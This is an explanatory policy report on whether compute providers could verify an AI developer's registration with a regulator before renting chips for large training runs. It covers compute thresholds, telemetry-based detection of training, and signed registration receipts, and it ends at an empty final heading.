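# Checking an AI developer's registration with a regulator before renting it computing power for a large training run

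## What a registration check would be and where the idea came from

A registration check is a proposed duty for companies that rent out computing power. Before supplying chips for a very large AI training run, the company would verify that the model's developer had notified, or registered with, the responsible regulator, and it would refuse any developer that could not show this. The proposal grew out of know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require banks to establish who a customer is before serving them. It first appeared in recognisable form in a few sentences of a long research paper from March 2024.

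### Training runs and the companies that host them

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further. Thousands of chips process data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at each step. Lawmakers measure the size of a run in operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps the chips perform, and attach duties to a compute threshold, which is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in New York. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a developer would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading chip at the time, for 90 days to perform 10^26 operations, assuming the chips averaged 34% of their top speed.

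Few developers own that many chips. A data centre of this size has a high upfront cost, and large operators run chips more cheaply than small ones, so many developers rent from a compute provider, usually a cloud company. (EU law calls the developer the "provider" of its model, not to be confused with the compute provider.) In 2024 OpenAI worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google, while Google and Meta trained on their own machines. In these partnerships, the compute provider knows who its customer is. For example, Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) describes a supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips, which the company built for OpenAI's exclusive use.

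Providers are a plausible checkpoint for three reasons. First, there are few of them to regulate, far fewer than there are banks. Second, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that providers bill by the chip-hour, and that anyone who knows the type of chip can convert chip-hours into operations without reading the customer's code or data. Third, a provider can cut off rented access at any moment, whereas a government cannot recall a chip once it has let it leave the country.

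Close ties between providers and developers can also weaken the check. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with a financial stake in its customer has an unusually strong incentive to collude in false reporting, and they want extra outside scrutiny for such pairs. They would also count a company that trains in its own data centres as a compute provider, so that it could not escape the rules by calling the work internal. But that company would be checking itself, which is a weaker safeguard than a check by an outsider.

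### What a regulator can do with a notification, a registration, a filing or a licence

The provider would be verifying the developer's registration status, and the legal act behind that status differs from one country to the next.

In a notification, the developer tells the regulator that a model or a training run exists. The regulator can then ask questions or open an investigation, but it has no decision to make and may never issue a document that a third party could inspect.

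A registration creates an entry in a register. The regulator can look up who is responsible for a model, and so can everyone else if the register is public. The regulator may also have the power to remove an entry. A filing is a set of documents that the developer submits to an authority. Some authorities only store the documents. Others examine them and issue a number only if satisfied, which makes the filing much like a licence, a permission that the regulator can refuse, make subject to conditions or withdraw.

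Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) rely on this distinction in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They present registration as a way for governments to learn who is building the largest models, with no further requirements for now, and contrast it with the licences that lawyers, hospitals and insurers need. They write that a licensing regime might come later, with registration as its foundation.

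Registration becomes more like licensing once somebody else has to act on the register. Under the proposed scheme, a developer that made deceptive disclosures could lose its registration, and it would be unlawful to use a model without one. If access to chips also depended on registration, a regulator that could strike developers off would hold much of the power of a licensing authority, though it would use that power after the fact. A regulator that took three months to confirm a notification would also delay a training run by three months, even if it had no right to refuse it. Anyone designing a registration check for a scheme that lawmakers presented as purely informational would have to address this, for instance by accepting the developer's own dated submission as proof.

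### From identity checks to proof of notification

Microsoft published its blueprint on 25 May 2023, a week after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Congress for a licensing regime. Microsoft endorsed that call and proposed licences at two levels. A developer would need one for a highly capable model, on conditions that might include advance notice of large training runs. The operator of an AI data centre would need another, based on its security and possibly its compliance with export controls. Much of the checking in this plan runs in the opposite direction from a registration check, because the developer has to "know the cloud", meaning it must make sure it uses a licensed data centre. Operators would in turn identify the customers who use a model, at least in sensitive cases.

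In one passage, Microsoft goes further and suggests that data-centre operators with know-your-customer procedures could help reassure regulators that developers hold the right licences, perhaps by reporting any use of computing power that looks like a large training run. The blueprint is the earliest of these texts to connect the provider with the developer's legal status. But the provider would report to the regulator, which would then investigate. Microsoft did not propose that cloud operators turn away developers without a licence.

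Hadfield and her co-authors followed in July with their registry, which would be confidential and would cover models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Developers would disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Nobody could lawfully deploy or use an unregistered model, so businesses would have their own reason to demand proof of registration, and developers could expect requests for it from their "users, customers, or service providers". A cloud company is a service provider in the ordinary sense, so one could read a registration check into that phrase, but it would be a stretch. Hadfield and her co-authors do not mention compute providers, and their prohibition covers only deployment and use, so a developer could finish training before anyone had grounds to ask for proof.

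The same month, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government track the data centres able to produce the most capable "frontier" models and require "Know Your Customer"-style checks on people who use large amounts of computing power. In October, Egan and Heim worked out a detailed scheme of this kind. They would set the threshold at roughly the number of operations used to train the best models of the day, such as GPT-4, which they estimated cost about $50 million to train, so that the scheme would cover only a handful of customers. A provider would track each customer's accumulated use and start the checks before the customer reached the threshold.

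The provider then collects much the same information as a bank: proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, the people who own at least 25% of the company or control it in some other way, and a general statement of what the computing power is for. It checks the answers against government registries and sanctions lists, and reports customers that fit a high-risk profile. These registries are ordinary government records used to confirm identity. The United States had no register of AI developers for a provider to consult, and Egan and Heim do not ask for one.

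They do allow for it. They write that if the government made the leading companies' voluntary safety commitments compulsory, the same procedure could confirm that a customer complied "before permitting access". A registration check is a modest version of that step, since it is far easier to confirm that a developer has sent in a form than to confirm that it follows safe development practices.

Their account of the banking precedent is also cautionary. American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, and customers responded by splitting their transactions to stay below the reporting limit.

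Heim, Egan and six co-authors published the fullest treatment in March 2024. They describe four possible roles for compute providers. A securer protects models and data against theft. A record keeper keeps information about who used how much computing power. A verifier checks a customer's identity, or whether the work on the chips matches what the customer has declared. An enforcer limits or withdraws access.

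The registration check appears twice in this scheme, once under verification and once under enforcement. Heim and colleagues write that a provider could ask a developer to prove that it had notified the government of a training run above the threshold, and grant access only after seeing the proof. Regulation could also make this compulsory by requiring providers to withhold computing power until the developer shows that it has taken the necessary regulatory steps. If the check is voluntary, a provider that asks for proof risks losing the customer to a competitor that does not. A legal duty removes that risk, at least among providers under the same law.

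These short passages are the clearest statement of the idea in the literature of those two years, but they do not specify what the proof would look like, who would issue it or how a provider would detect a forgery. The paper describes itself as a conceptual model rather than a policy ready for adoption. It lists work that would have to come first, including formal rules on who may have computing power at a given scale and formal channels between providers and regulators.

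*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, September 2024), which Hadfield also co-wrote, supplies some of the missing details about how a third party could consult the national registry. It assigns the check to users of the finished model, such as a phone maker that builds it into a product, rather than to compute providers. The regulator would keep most of the information confidential but publish a searchable list of registered models, each with a unique identifier. It would also issue digital certificates comparable to those that let a browser recognise a genuine website. Businesses that used an unregistered model would face fines. The report expressly rejects licensing. It sets the deadline for registration at deployment, so a compute provider that checked before training would find no entry for the model.

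Later writing has mostly focused on checking customers' identity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers deny computing power above a threshold to "unverified users", with verification covering users' identity and intentions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes KYC for computing power as checking identity, ownership, key personnel and stated purpose. One probable reason for this focus is that banks already offer a model for identity checks, while checking registration requires a register, and these rarely existed in 2023 and 2024.

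*Beyond Training* (2026) reports an argument by a writer named Alexander that control through cloud companies is partly obsolete because anyone can download and run efficient open-weight models. The argument is strongest against attempts to govern how people use models, since use no longer depends on a few cloud companies. It is weaker against a check on training runs above 10^25 or 10^26 operations, which still need a great many chips. But if developers can reach worrying capabilities well below the threshold, the check would miss the models that matter even if it worked as designed.

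### The law in December 2026

No law in force in the EU, the United States or China appears to require a compute provider to verify a developer's registration before a training run. The European, New York and Chinese duties to notify, disclose or file apply to companies that develop models or offer them to the public. US federal vetting of frontier models is voluntary, and Third Way's *Check Before Launch* criticizes it because developers can withdraw at any time. Smaller jurisdictions are harder to be certain about, because such a duty could be part of a cloud or telecommunications law and attract little notice.

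The most similar measure is a US export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on who owns or controls their customers. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

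In October 2023 Egan and Heim wrote that American cloud companies had no duty to verify who their customers were before selling them advanced computing power. The new rule fills part of that gap, and it shows that a government is willing to make the supply of chips depend on what a data centre knows about its customers. The data centre has to find out a customer's nationality and ownership, but whether the customer has registered with a regulator does not affect the result. A French developer that had notified no regulator would pass, for example.

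### Five tests for an existing scheme

A provider could carry out a registration check under an existing scheme only if five things were true of it.

1. The duty to register arises before training. If the developer owes the regulator nothing until it releases the model, the provider has nothing to ask for when it signs the contract.

2. The duty covers the run. Some registers list companies and others list models, and an entry for last year's model is no evidence about the run that starts tomorrow. A scheme may also exempt a developer because of its size, its revenue or its location.

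3. The provider can see the registration. A confidential register protects trade secrets, but it leaves the provider with only the developer's word unless the regulator issues a receipt or answers enquiries.

4. The provider can match the registration to its customer. The company that signs the contract may be a subsidiary, a reseller or a research partner, with a different name from the one in the register.

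5. The provider may refuse, or must. Permission can come from a clause in the rental contract, while an obligation needs a law. A provider that is merely free to refuse is also free to look away, and the developers with the largest runs are often its most valuable customers.

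## How a compute provider can tell that a training run needs registration

A provider has to know which customers to ask for proof of registration. It can convert the chip-hours on its invoices into operations with a single multiplication. Finding out what a customer is using the chips for is harder, and finding out what the customer is doing on another company's chips is harder still.

### From chip-hours to operations

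The European Commission (2025) gives the formula in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds and H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second. U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. It stays well below 100% because chips wait part of the time for data or for the result of an earlier step. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, gives a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models.

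Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilisation it sustains 4×10^14. To perform 10^26 operations at that speed takes 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, which is 29 days on 100,000 chips. For 10^25 operations, 10,000 chips need the same 29 days. (By this formula, the 60,000-chip rental that Heim and colleagues give as an example of 10^26 operations would produce about 1.6×10^26. Some 38,000 chips would be enough.)

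Newer chips reach the registration threshold sooner. Nvidia's B200, in common use in 2026, peaks at about 2.25×10^15 operations per second in the same format. The table shows how much the time needed depends on the chip and the assumed utilisation.

| Chip | Utilisation | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Time on 100,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 20% | 139 million | 58 days |
| H100 | 40% | 69 million | 29 days |
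| H100 | 60% | 46 million | 19 days |
| B200 | 20% | 62 million | 26 days |
| B200 | 40% | 31 million | 13 days |
| B200 | 60% | 21 million | 9 days |

A customer who rents 100,000 H100s for 29 days could therefore perform anywhere from 0.5×10^26 to 1.5×10^26 operations, and the threshold of 10^26 is in the middle of that range. The number format adds to the uncertainty. As Erben and colleagues explain, halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. At 40% utilisation in an 8-bit format, the 100,000 B200s would pass 10^26 in about six days.

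Developers have a second method, which needs no information about chips. For many language models, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). Erben and colleagues apply this to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and get 3.8×10^25 operations, compared with 4.06×10^25 from a more detailed count. A provider usually cannot do this calculation, because developers tend to treat the size of their training data as a trade secret. A regulator that receives both estimates can compare them, and the two normally agree to within a factor of two.

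The Commission accepts a developer's estimate if it is accurate to within 30%. A developer could report 0.8×10^25 operations in good faith for a run that took 1.04×10^25. The provider's and developer's figures will sometimes fall on opposite sides of the threshold even when neither has done anything wrong, so a registration check needs a rule about whose figure counts.

### What the provider can see

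Heim and colleagues list the data that compute providers hold. Billing records show which chips a customer reserved and for how long, and are hard for the customer to falsify. Providers also track power consumption and the traffic between machines, because they need both to keep a cluster running. Some collect readings from individual chips, such as how busy the processor cores and memory are. By design, providers do not look at the customer's code or training data.

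Billing records give an upper limit on how much computing the customer could have done. They do not show whether the customer used all of it for one training run, for many small experiments or for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. To tell these uses apart, Heim and colleagues look for the signs they expect of a very large training run: tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network, all busy at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data among themselves in regular patterns and sending little to the internet. Large-scale inference, by contrast, involves steady internet traffic. In interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, six commercial providers told the researchers they often already collected this sort of data to understand and optimise their customers' workloads.

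Workload classifiers may not be accurate enough for a compute provider to rely on. Some have reached about 95% accuracy, but mostly on workloads that researchers ran themselves, and even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) got better results in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine readings a second apart that Nvidia chips supply anyway, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of chip. Their classifier recognised training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. Training is recognisable partly because learning from a token takes about three times as many operations as processing it. The computer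 has to work backwards through the model to adjust it, and this extra work uses energy.

They also tried to fool the classifier. When they disguised single-chip training jobs with full knowledge of how an earlier version worked, the improved classifier detected between 43% and 87% of previously unseen disguises. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging for a registration check, which concerns only very large runs, but those runs use thousands of chips and the largest machine in the experiment had eight.

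A sensor outside the chip can also be used to identify training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. A cloud company checking a tenant gains little from such a probe, because the tenant does not control the machine's built-in readings. The probe is more useful to a regulator that distrusts the provider, for instance because the provider trains models itself.

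The evidence is thinner at the scale of a whole data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that relies on the rhythm of training, in which the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. The method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated power data, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Nobody yet knows how it would perform on a real facility with other equipment on the same supply.

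Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers what they intend to run and then check the answer. In November 2026, Kimpson tested a version of this on one H200 chip in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The monitor was trained to recognise the declared work from the chip's supply current and flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate, 10,000 chips monitored separately would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour, so a provider would have to combine readings from many chips.

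These error rates are tolerable if the provider first filters by size. Suppose 50 customers rent enough chips to reach a threshold and none is training a model. A 3% error rate would produce one or two wrong flags, and the provider could resolve each by asking the customer. The same rate across every customer of a large cloud company would produce too many wrong flags to resolve this way.

Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that classification works only while the two leave distinct traces. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from the grades they receive, already combines training and inference. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on language models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, generating answers made up 43.8% of the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger model,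 updating the model 43.5% and grading 12.7%. A classifier that recognised only the updating would miss more than half of the work.

### Checking the contract or measuring the use

A provider could base the check on the size of the contract, multiplying the number of reserved chips by the rental period and comparing the result with a trigger for that type of chip. To avoid missing a run, it would assume high utilisation. At 60% utilisation, the trigger for H100s would be 46 million chip-hours for a threshold of 10^26 operations and 4.6 million for 10^25. These triggers would be halved if the provider also allowed for 8-bit training. The provider would not need to monitor the run, and it could check before training starts, when a refusal would not interrupt anything.

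But a provider can tell little about a contract's purpose from its size. A company that rents 10,000 H100s for a year to answer its users' questions buys about 88 million chip-hours, well above the higher trigger, and may never train a model. A provider that looks only at contract size can also miss a large training run, because some customers rent by the hour with no fixed term and others extend a contract that was small when they signed it.

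Measured use is more accurate. The provider adds up the operations that the chips perform and, if its classifier is good enough, leaves out inference. But this method identifies a run only after it has begun. If the provider is alerted at half of 10^26 operations, a developer with 100,000 H100s will reach the threshold in another two weeks, and one with 100,000 B200s in about six days. If the regulator takes longer than that to confirm a registration, the provider has to choose between stopping a paying customer's run and letting it finish.

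Erben and colleagues describe how a developer becomes more certain of a model's size as the training run approaches. When it plans its infrastructure, three to twelve months ahead, it has only a rough idea. Small trial runs two to six weeks before the start improve the estimate. The developer is highly confident of the figure only when it commits the chips to a final configuration, between a few days and two weeks before training. A long lease on a large cluster will often be signed during the planning stage, when a customer could truthfully say that it does not know whether it will cross the threshold.

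A workable design would therefore use the contract to identify the customer and have it promise to show its registration later, before it starts any run above the threshold. The provider would then use its measurements to look for runs that started without a registration. Heim and colleagues outline a similar procedure, in which the provider collects declarations, tests them automatically and follows up the doubtful cases. The design would leave the provider a few days to verify the registration, so verification would have to be quick.

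### Why one provider may see only part of the total

The laws count computation beyond the main training run. Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data) and the generation of artificial training data that are not publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computation for all 100. New York's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

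The EU does not count other work toward the threshold, including safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a separate model that grades answers. A provider cannot tell from power readings which work counts, because generating text looks identical on the chips whether the text is for training data or a safety test. The provider can establish that a customer may have crossed the threshold, but only the developer can work out the total that counts under the law.

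The later stages of training can use enough computation to take a model over the registration threshold. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculates how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a model's initial training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. The largest commercial models are hundreds of times bigger, so their best share could be quite different. If it were 28%, a model could reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations with an initial run of 7.2×10^24 and reinforcement learning of 2.8×10^24. If different providers hosted the two stages, each would see a run below the threshold and have no reason to ask about registration.

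A training run is also harder to assess when the customer starts from another company's model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's guide to the guidelines, later training by the original developer counts as part of the same model, but another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties once its own training uses more than a third of the original computation. For a model that took 10^25 operations, that threshold is about 3.3×10^24. To recognise that a job crosses it, the provider would have to know which model the customer started from and how much computation went into that model.

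When a developer uses several providers, as Anthropic has done, no single invoice shows the total, though this need not be a sign of evasion. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes newer methods that let distant groups of chips train one model while communicating rarely. The sites that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A provider might still notice from the volume and destination of the traffic that its cluster is working with another, but according to the paper this would probably be difficult unless providers share information.

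Heim and colleagues propose that providers look at the rate of computation as well as the total. For example, a provider could question any customer whose cluster can perform 10^26 operations within 90 days (about 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation), even if the customer has booked it for only a month. This would catch a developer that moves a half-trained model from one large provider to the next, but not one that divides the work among many small clusters.

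If a developer splits a training run among several providers, somebody has to add up the computing power used at each. Egan and Heim call for providers to cooperate, and want the US government to explain what antitrust law allows them to share, since they are competitors and would be exchanging details about their customers. Alternatively, the regulator could calculate the total from each provider's confidential reports. The cheapest option is to require the developer to declare its cumulative total, including work done elsewhere, and to penalise false declarations. That would deal with developers that are careless or unsure of the rules, but it relies on the developer's own word.

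### Whether size is the right thing to measure

All of this assumes that the number of operations is worth knowing. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about using compute thresholds. Some, including Heim and Koessler (2024) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, think the thresholds are useful if regulators design them well. Others, including the computer scientist Sara Hooker, would avoid them because they consider them poor proxies for risk. A third group would accept them only in combination with measures more closely tied to harm.

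The critics have good evidence. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. Thresholds also treat different kinds of model alike, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the amount of computation varies greatly between models for text, images and other types of data. A little extra training can also improve a model noticeably. Erben and colleagues describe a technique that raised the average test score of a version of Llama 3.1 405B from 58.2 to 61.2 using about 5×10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training. In *MiMo-V2.6*, $2.6 million of reinforcement learning raised the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, from 58.4 to 72.6. Training runs this small would add very little to a provider's running total.

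Lowering the threshold is not an easy remedy. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that small models are already sufficient for some harmful campaigns, such as the mass production of fake content. It also finds that a single academic experiment in biomedical research used enough computation to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop research like this, and a provider would have to check registrations for a large part of its customers. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because they expected more models to cross the lower threshold than the regulator could examine. Their forecasts for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007.

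The main argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate the number of operations from its plans before training. Nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, and figures on how many people use it become available only after release. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so the duty to register falls mostly on companies that can afford to comply. Outsiders can verify the amount of compute without seeing the model. *The California Report* concludes that compute thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as a cheap first filter for deciding who deserves a closer look.

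A computation threshold is easier to defend for registration than for heavier duties. A developer that crosses it with a harmless model only has to submit some information, which costs little compared with the training run. The threshold misses dangerous models trained with less computation, so a regulator would need other ways to find those, such as testing models after release. But when a provider is deciding whether to rent out 100,000 chips, the planned amount of computation is the only one of these measures it can check.

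## Ways a developer could prove its registration to a compute provider

Once a provider has identified a customer whose run may cross the threshold, it must check whether the right company has registered that run and whether the registration is still in force. The provider can take the customer's word, check a public list, look up a registration number, check a receipt signed by the regulator, or ask the regulator directly. These five kinds of evidence differ in how easy they are to fake, how quickly they go out of date and how much they reveal about the run.

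### A statement in the contract

The simplest proof is a contract clause in which the developer states that it has submitted every notification the law requires for the run. The provider can check only that someone with authority signed the contract. The statement can be false from the start, or become false when the developer enlarges the run.

The clause is still worth having because a developer that signs it cannot later say that nobody asked, and the provider can end the rental if the statement turns out to be false. It requires no help from the regulator, and it can also cover facts that may not be in any register, such as how much computation the developer has used at other providers.

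The developer could give the provider a copy of its submission, but anyone can edit a copy. A time stamp from an independent service proves that a file existed on a certain date and has not changed since, but not that the developer sent it to anyone. With registered electronic delivery, as with registered post, an independent company records that the file reached the regulator. Where the law requires only a notification, that record could be sufficient proof, and the regulator would not have to issue anything.

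### A public list or a number to query

If the regulator publishes a list of registered developers, the developer sends nothing and the provider looks up its name, much as some companies already do under laws on housing, packaging and web hosting. The provider verifies that the name was on the list that day. A forger would have to alter the regulator's website or direct the provider to a fake one, so errors are more likely to come from similar company names or late updates. A provider that downloads the whole list does not reveal which customer it is checking. But the list is public, so if it includes planned runs, competitors would learn what a developer is about to train.

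A developer can give its registration number to the provider, which checks it in the regulator's database, so the register doesn't have to be public. Because a company can copy another's number, the provider should also submit the developer's name, and the database should confirm that the two match. The answer is correct at the moment of the query, and the provider learns only what the database returns. The regulator learns which provider is asking about which developer. If the database is down when a run is due to start, somebody has to decide whether to delay the run.

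### A receipt with the regulator's digital signature

The regulator can instead send the developer a digitally signed receipt, which the developer forwards to any provider that asks. The signature lets the provider check the receipt's origin without contacting the regulator.

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The regulator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software reduces the receipt to a fingerprint, a number that changes if anybody alters a single letter, and then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that matches the fingerprint, and anyone can use the public key to check the match.

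RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, shows how this is possible. In a small example, the public key is the numbers 3 and 33, the private key is 7 and the receipt's fingerprint is 4. The regulator raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The provider raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the same as the fingerprint. If somebody edited the receipt and its fingerprint became 5, the two would no longer match. With numbers this small, anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key. Real RSA keys use a number of more than 600 digits, which is impractical to factor.

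The provider has to be sure it has the regulator's real public key, because a forger who could substitute a different key could sign a false proof of registration that the provider would accept. The EU deals with this by publishing official lists of the services it trusts to issue signatures and seals.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a standard for signed documents of this kind. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2024) gives the example of a university degree, where the university issues the credential, the graduate holds it and an employer verifies it. For a registration, the regulator would issue the credential, the developer would hold it and the compute provider would verify it. Under *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), a credential contains one or more claims, details such as the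 issuer and the dates of validity, and a proof, usually a digital signature.

A valid signature shows who issued a credential and that nobody has changed it. As Sporny and colleagues point out, it does not show that the credential's claims are true, so a developer could describe its run falsely and still get a genuine receipt. This is a limited problem, because the provider only needs to know that the regulator received a notification, and the regulator is best placed to confirm that. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would also have providers confirm that customers comply with safety regulations, which a receipt for a notification does not show.

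The signature on a receipt would remain valid even after the regulator had struck the developer off. To deal with this, the regulator could put an expiry date on each receipt or publish a status list. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) gives a standard format for such a list. The regulator publishes a long string of zeros and ones, and each receipt states its position in the string. A one at that position means the receipt is no longer good. The regulator can use the list to revoke a receipt permanently or to suspend it and later lift the suspension. The shortest permitted list has 131,072 positions and takes up 16 kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes after compression if it contains few ones, so a provider could easily download it every day.

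EU law already recognises electronic seals, which do for an organisation what an electronic signature does for a person. The European Commission could put one on a registration receipt today. A planned European Business Wallet would make sealed receipts easier to use. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes the wallet as a digital tool for storing official attestations and presenting them to others. It would include seals, time stamps and registered delivery. A company could also authorise a business partner to request particular attestations, and later withdraw that permission. The proposal provides for issuing wallets to companies from outside the EU, which matters because many of the largest developers are American.

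The wallet is not available yet. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and MLex's *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval* (2026) reports that EU lawmakers approved a draft in September 2026. At the end of October, BILL's *Establishment of European Business Wallets*, an automated legislative tracker, still listed the proposal as under negotiation between Parliament and Council. The member states want a deal before the end of 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European business wallets* (2026). Under the Council's text, the Commission would have a year after the law enters into force to set the technical standards.

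### Asking the regulator directly

The provider can also write to the regulator, name the customer and the run, and wait for an official to reply. An official can deal with cases that a database handles badly, such as a company that changed its name last week. A seal on the reply would prevent forgery. Like the result of a database query, the reply is only good for the day the regulator gives it.

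This method is slow, and it requires the provider to tell the regulator about a customer's plans. The regulator may have a duty to keep the developer's filing confidential, even from the provider, so the provider and regulator would probably both want the developer's written consent. To prevent long delays, lawmakers could let the training run go ahead if the regulator doesn't reply within, say, five working days.

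Direct confirmation is therefore better kept for doubtful cases. For routine checks, a signed receipt is the strongest of the five options. The provider can verify it in seconds and keep it as evidence, and the regulator does not have to open its register. A contractual statement should accompany the receipt to cover what it leaves out.

### Matching the registration to the customer and the run

Any of these proofs can be genuine but concern the wrong company, because the customer may be a subsidiary or contractor of the registered developer. Companies in the same group often have nearly identical names, so a unique identifier is safer than a name. The Council's text would use the European Unique Identifier, which EU companies already have, and create a similar identifier for wallet owners without one.

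An identifier can show that the customer and the registered company are different legal entities, but not whether one is acting for the other. To establish that, the provider needs a signed statement from the registered company naming the customer and the order. The W3C standard allows for this because the holder of a credential need not be its subject, as when a parent holds a child's credentials. The business wallet would let a company link its own attestations to others in a chain, so a provider could check the receipt and the statement together.

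A company could authorise other people or companies to use its wallet, but under the Council's text this would not create or change a legal power of attorney, so the wallet would not settle who has legal authority to act for the company. *European business wallets*, an opinion on the proposal by the European Economic and Social Committee (an EU advisory body), calls for more harmonised rules on identity matching and mandates.

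Resellers rent chips from a large provider and then rent them out again, so the large provider may not know who the developer is. Egan and Heim suggest that providers investigate such sub-letting where relevant. The reseller could collect the developer's receipt and pass it on to the large provider. The large provider could make this a condition of supplying enough chips for a run above the threshold.

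Even if the provider has confirmed the company's identity, the company's registration may not cover the run. The provider needs a receipt from the regulator with a reference for that run and the dates it covers. A developer could also copy a digital receipt, show it to two providers and train two models. To prevent this, the provider could give the developer a random order code, which the developer would include in its notification and the regulator would repeat in the receipt. The receipt would then be valid for that order only. A developer that divided one run between two providers would include both codes.

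The provider could compare the dates and cluster size with those in the notification, but would otherwise rely on the developer's word that the job running on its chips is the one the notification describes.

### When there is no registration

A developer may be registered, unregistered because it is exempt, or unregistered in breach of the law. A provider that checks only the register cannot distinguish an exempt developer from one in breach, because neither has an entry.

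A developer may have no entry in the register for many lawful reasons. The run may be below the threshold, the law may not apply to the developer, or the duty to register may arise only when the model is released. New York's definition of a large frontier developer, for example, excludes companies below its revenue limit, however large their models.

Suppose 40 customers rent enough chips to prompt a check, and 10 have registered. Of the other 30, 28 are exempt and two are in breach. A provider that refused every unregistered customer would turn away 28 lawful customers to stop two unlawful ones, but if it accepted them all, it would rent to the two in breach.

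The provider therefore has to ask the 30 customers why they have not registered. It can check some answers against the size of the rental or the company's published accounts, but it is harder to confirm that a customer is only running a finished model for its users. Heim and colleagues suggest that developers of confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of a chip, might find ways to verify such information without exposing it.

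A provider is also poorly equipped to decide difficult legal questions. It could ask a customer claiming exemption for a signed statement of the grounds, refer doubtful cases to the regulator, and withhold the chips if the customer gives no plausible reason. Egan and Heim propose that providers keep records of the customers they refuse as well as those they supply, so that an investigator could later review the decisions.

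Lawmakers could make a missing entry more informative by requiring every customer that rents a cluster above a certain size to file. Exempt customers would file a short form stating why they are exempt. A missing entry would then be a breach in itself, and the provider would not have to interpret the law. The drawback is that many companies that are not training large models would have to do paperwork.

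### Keeping an unannounced run secret

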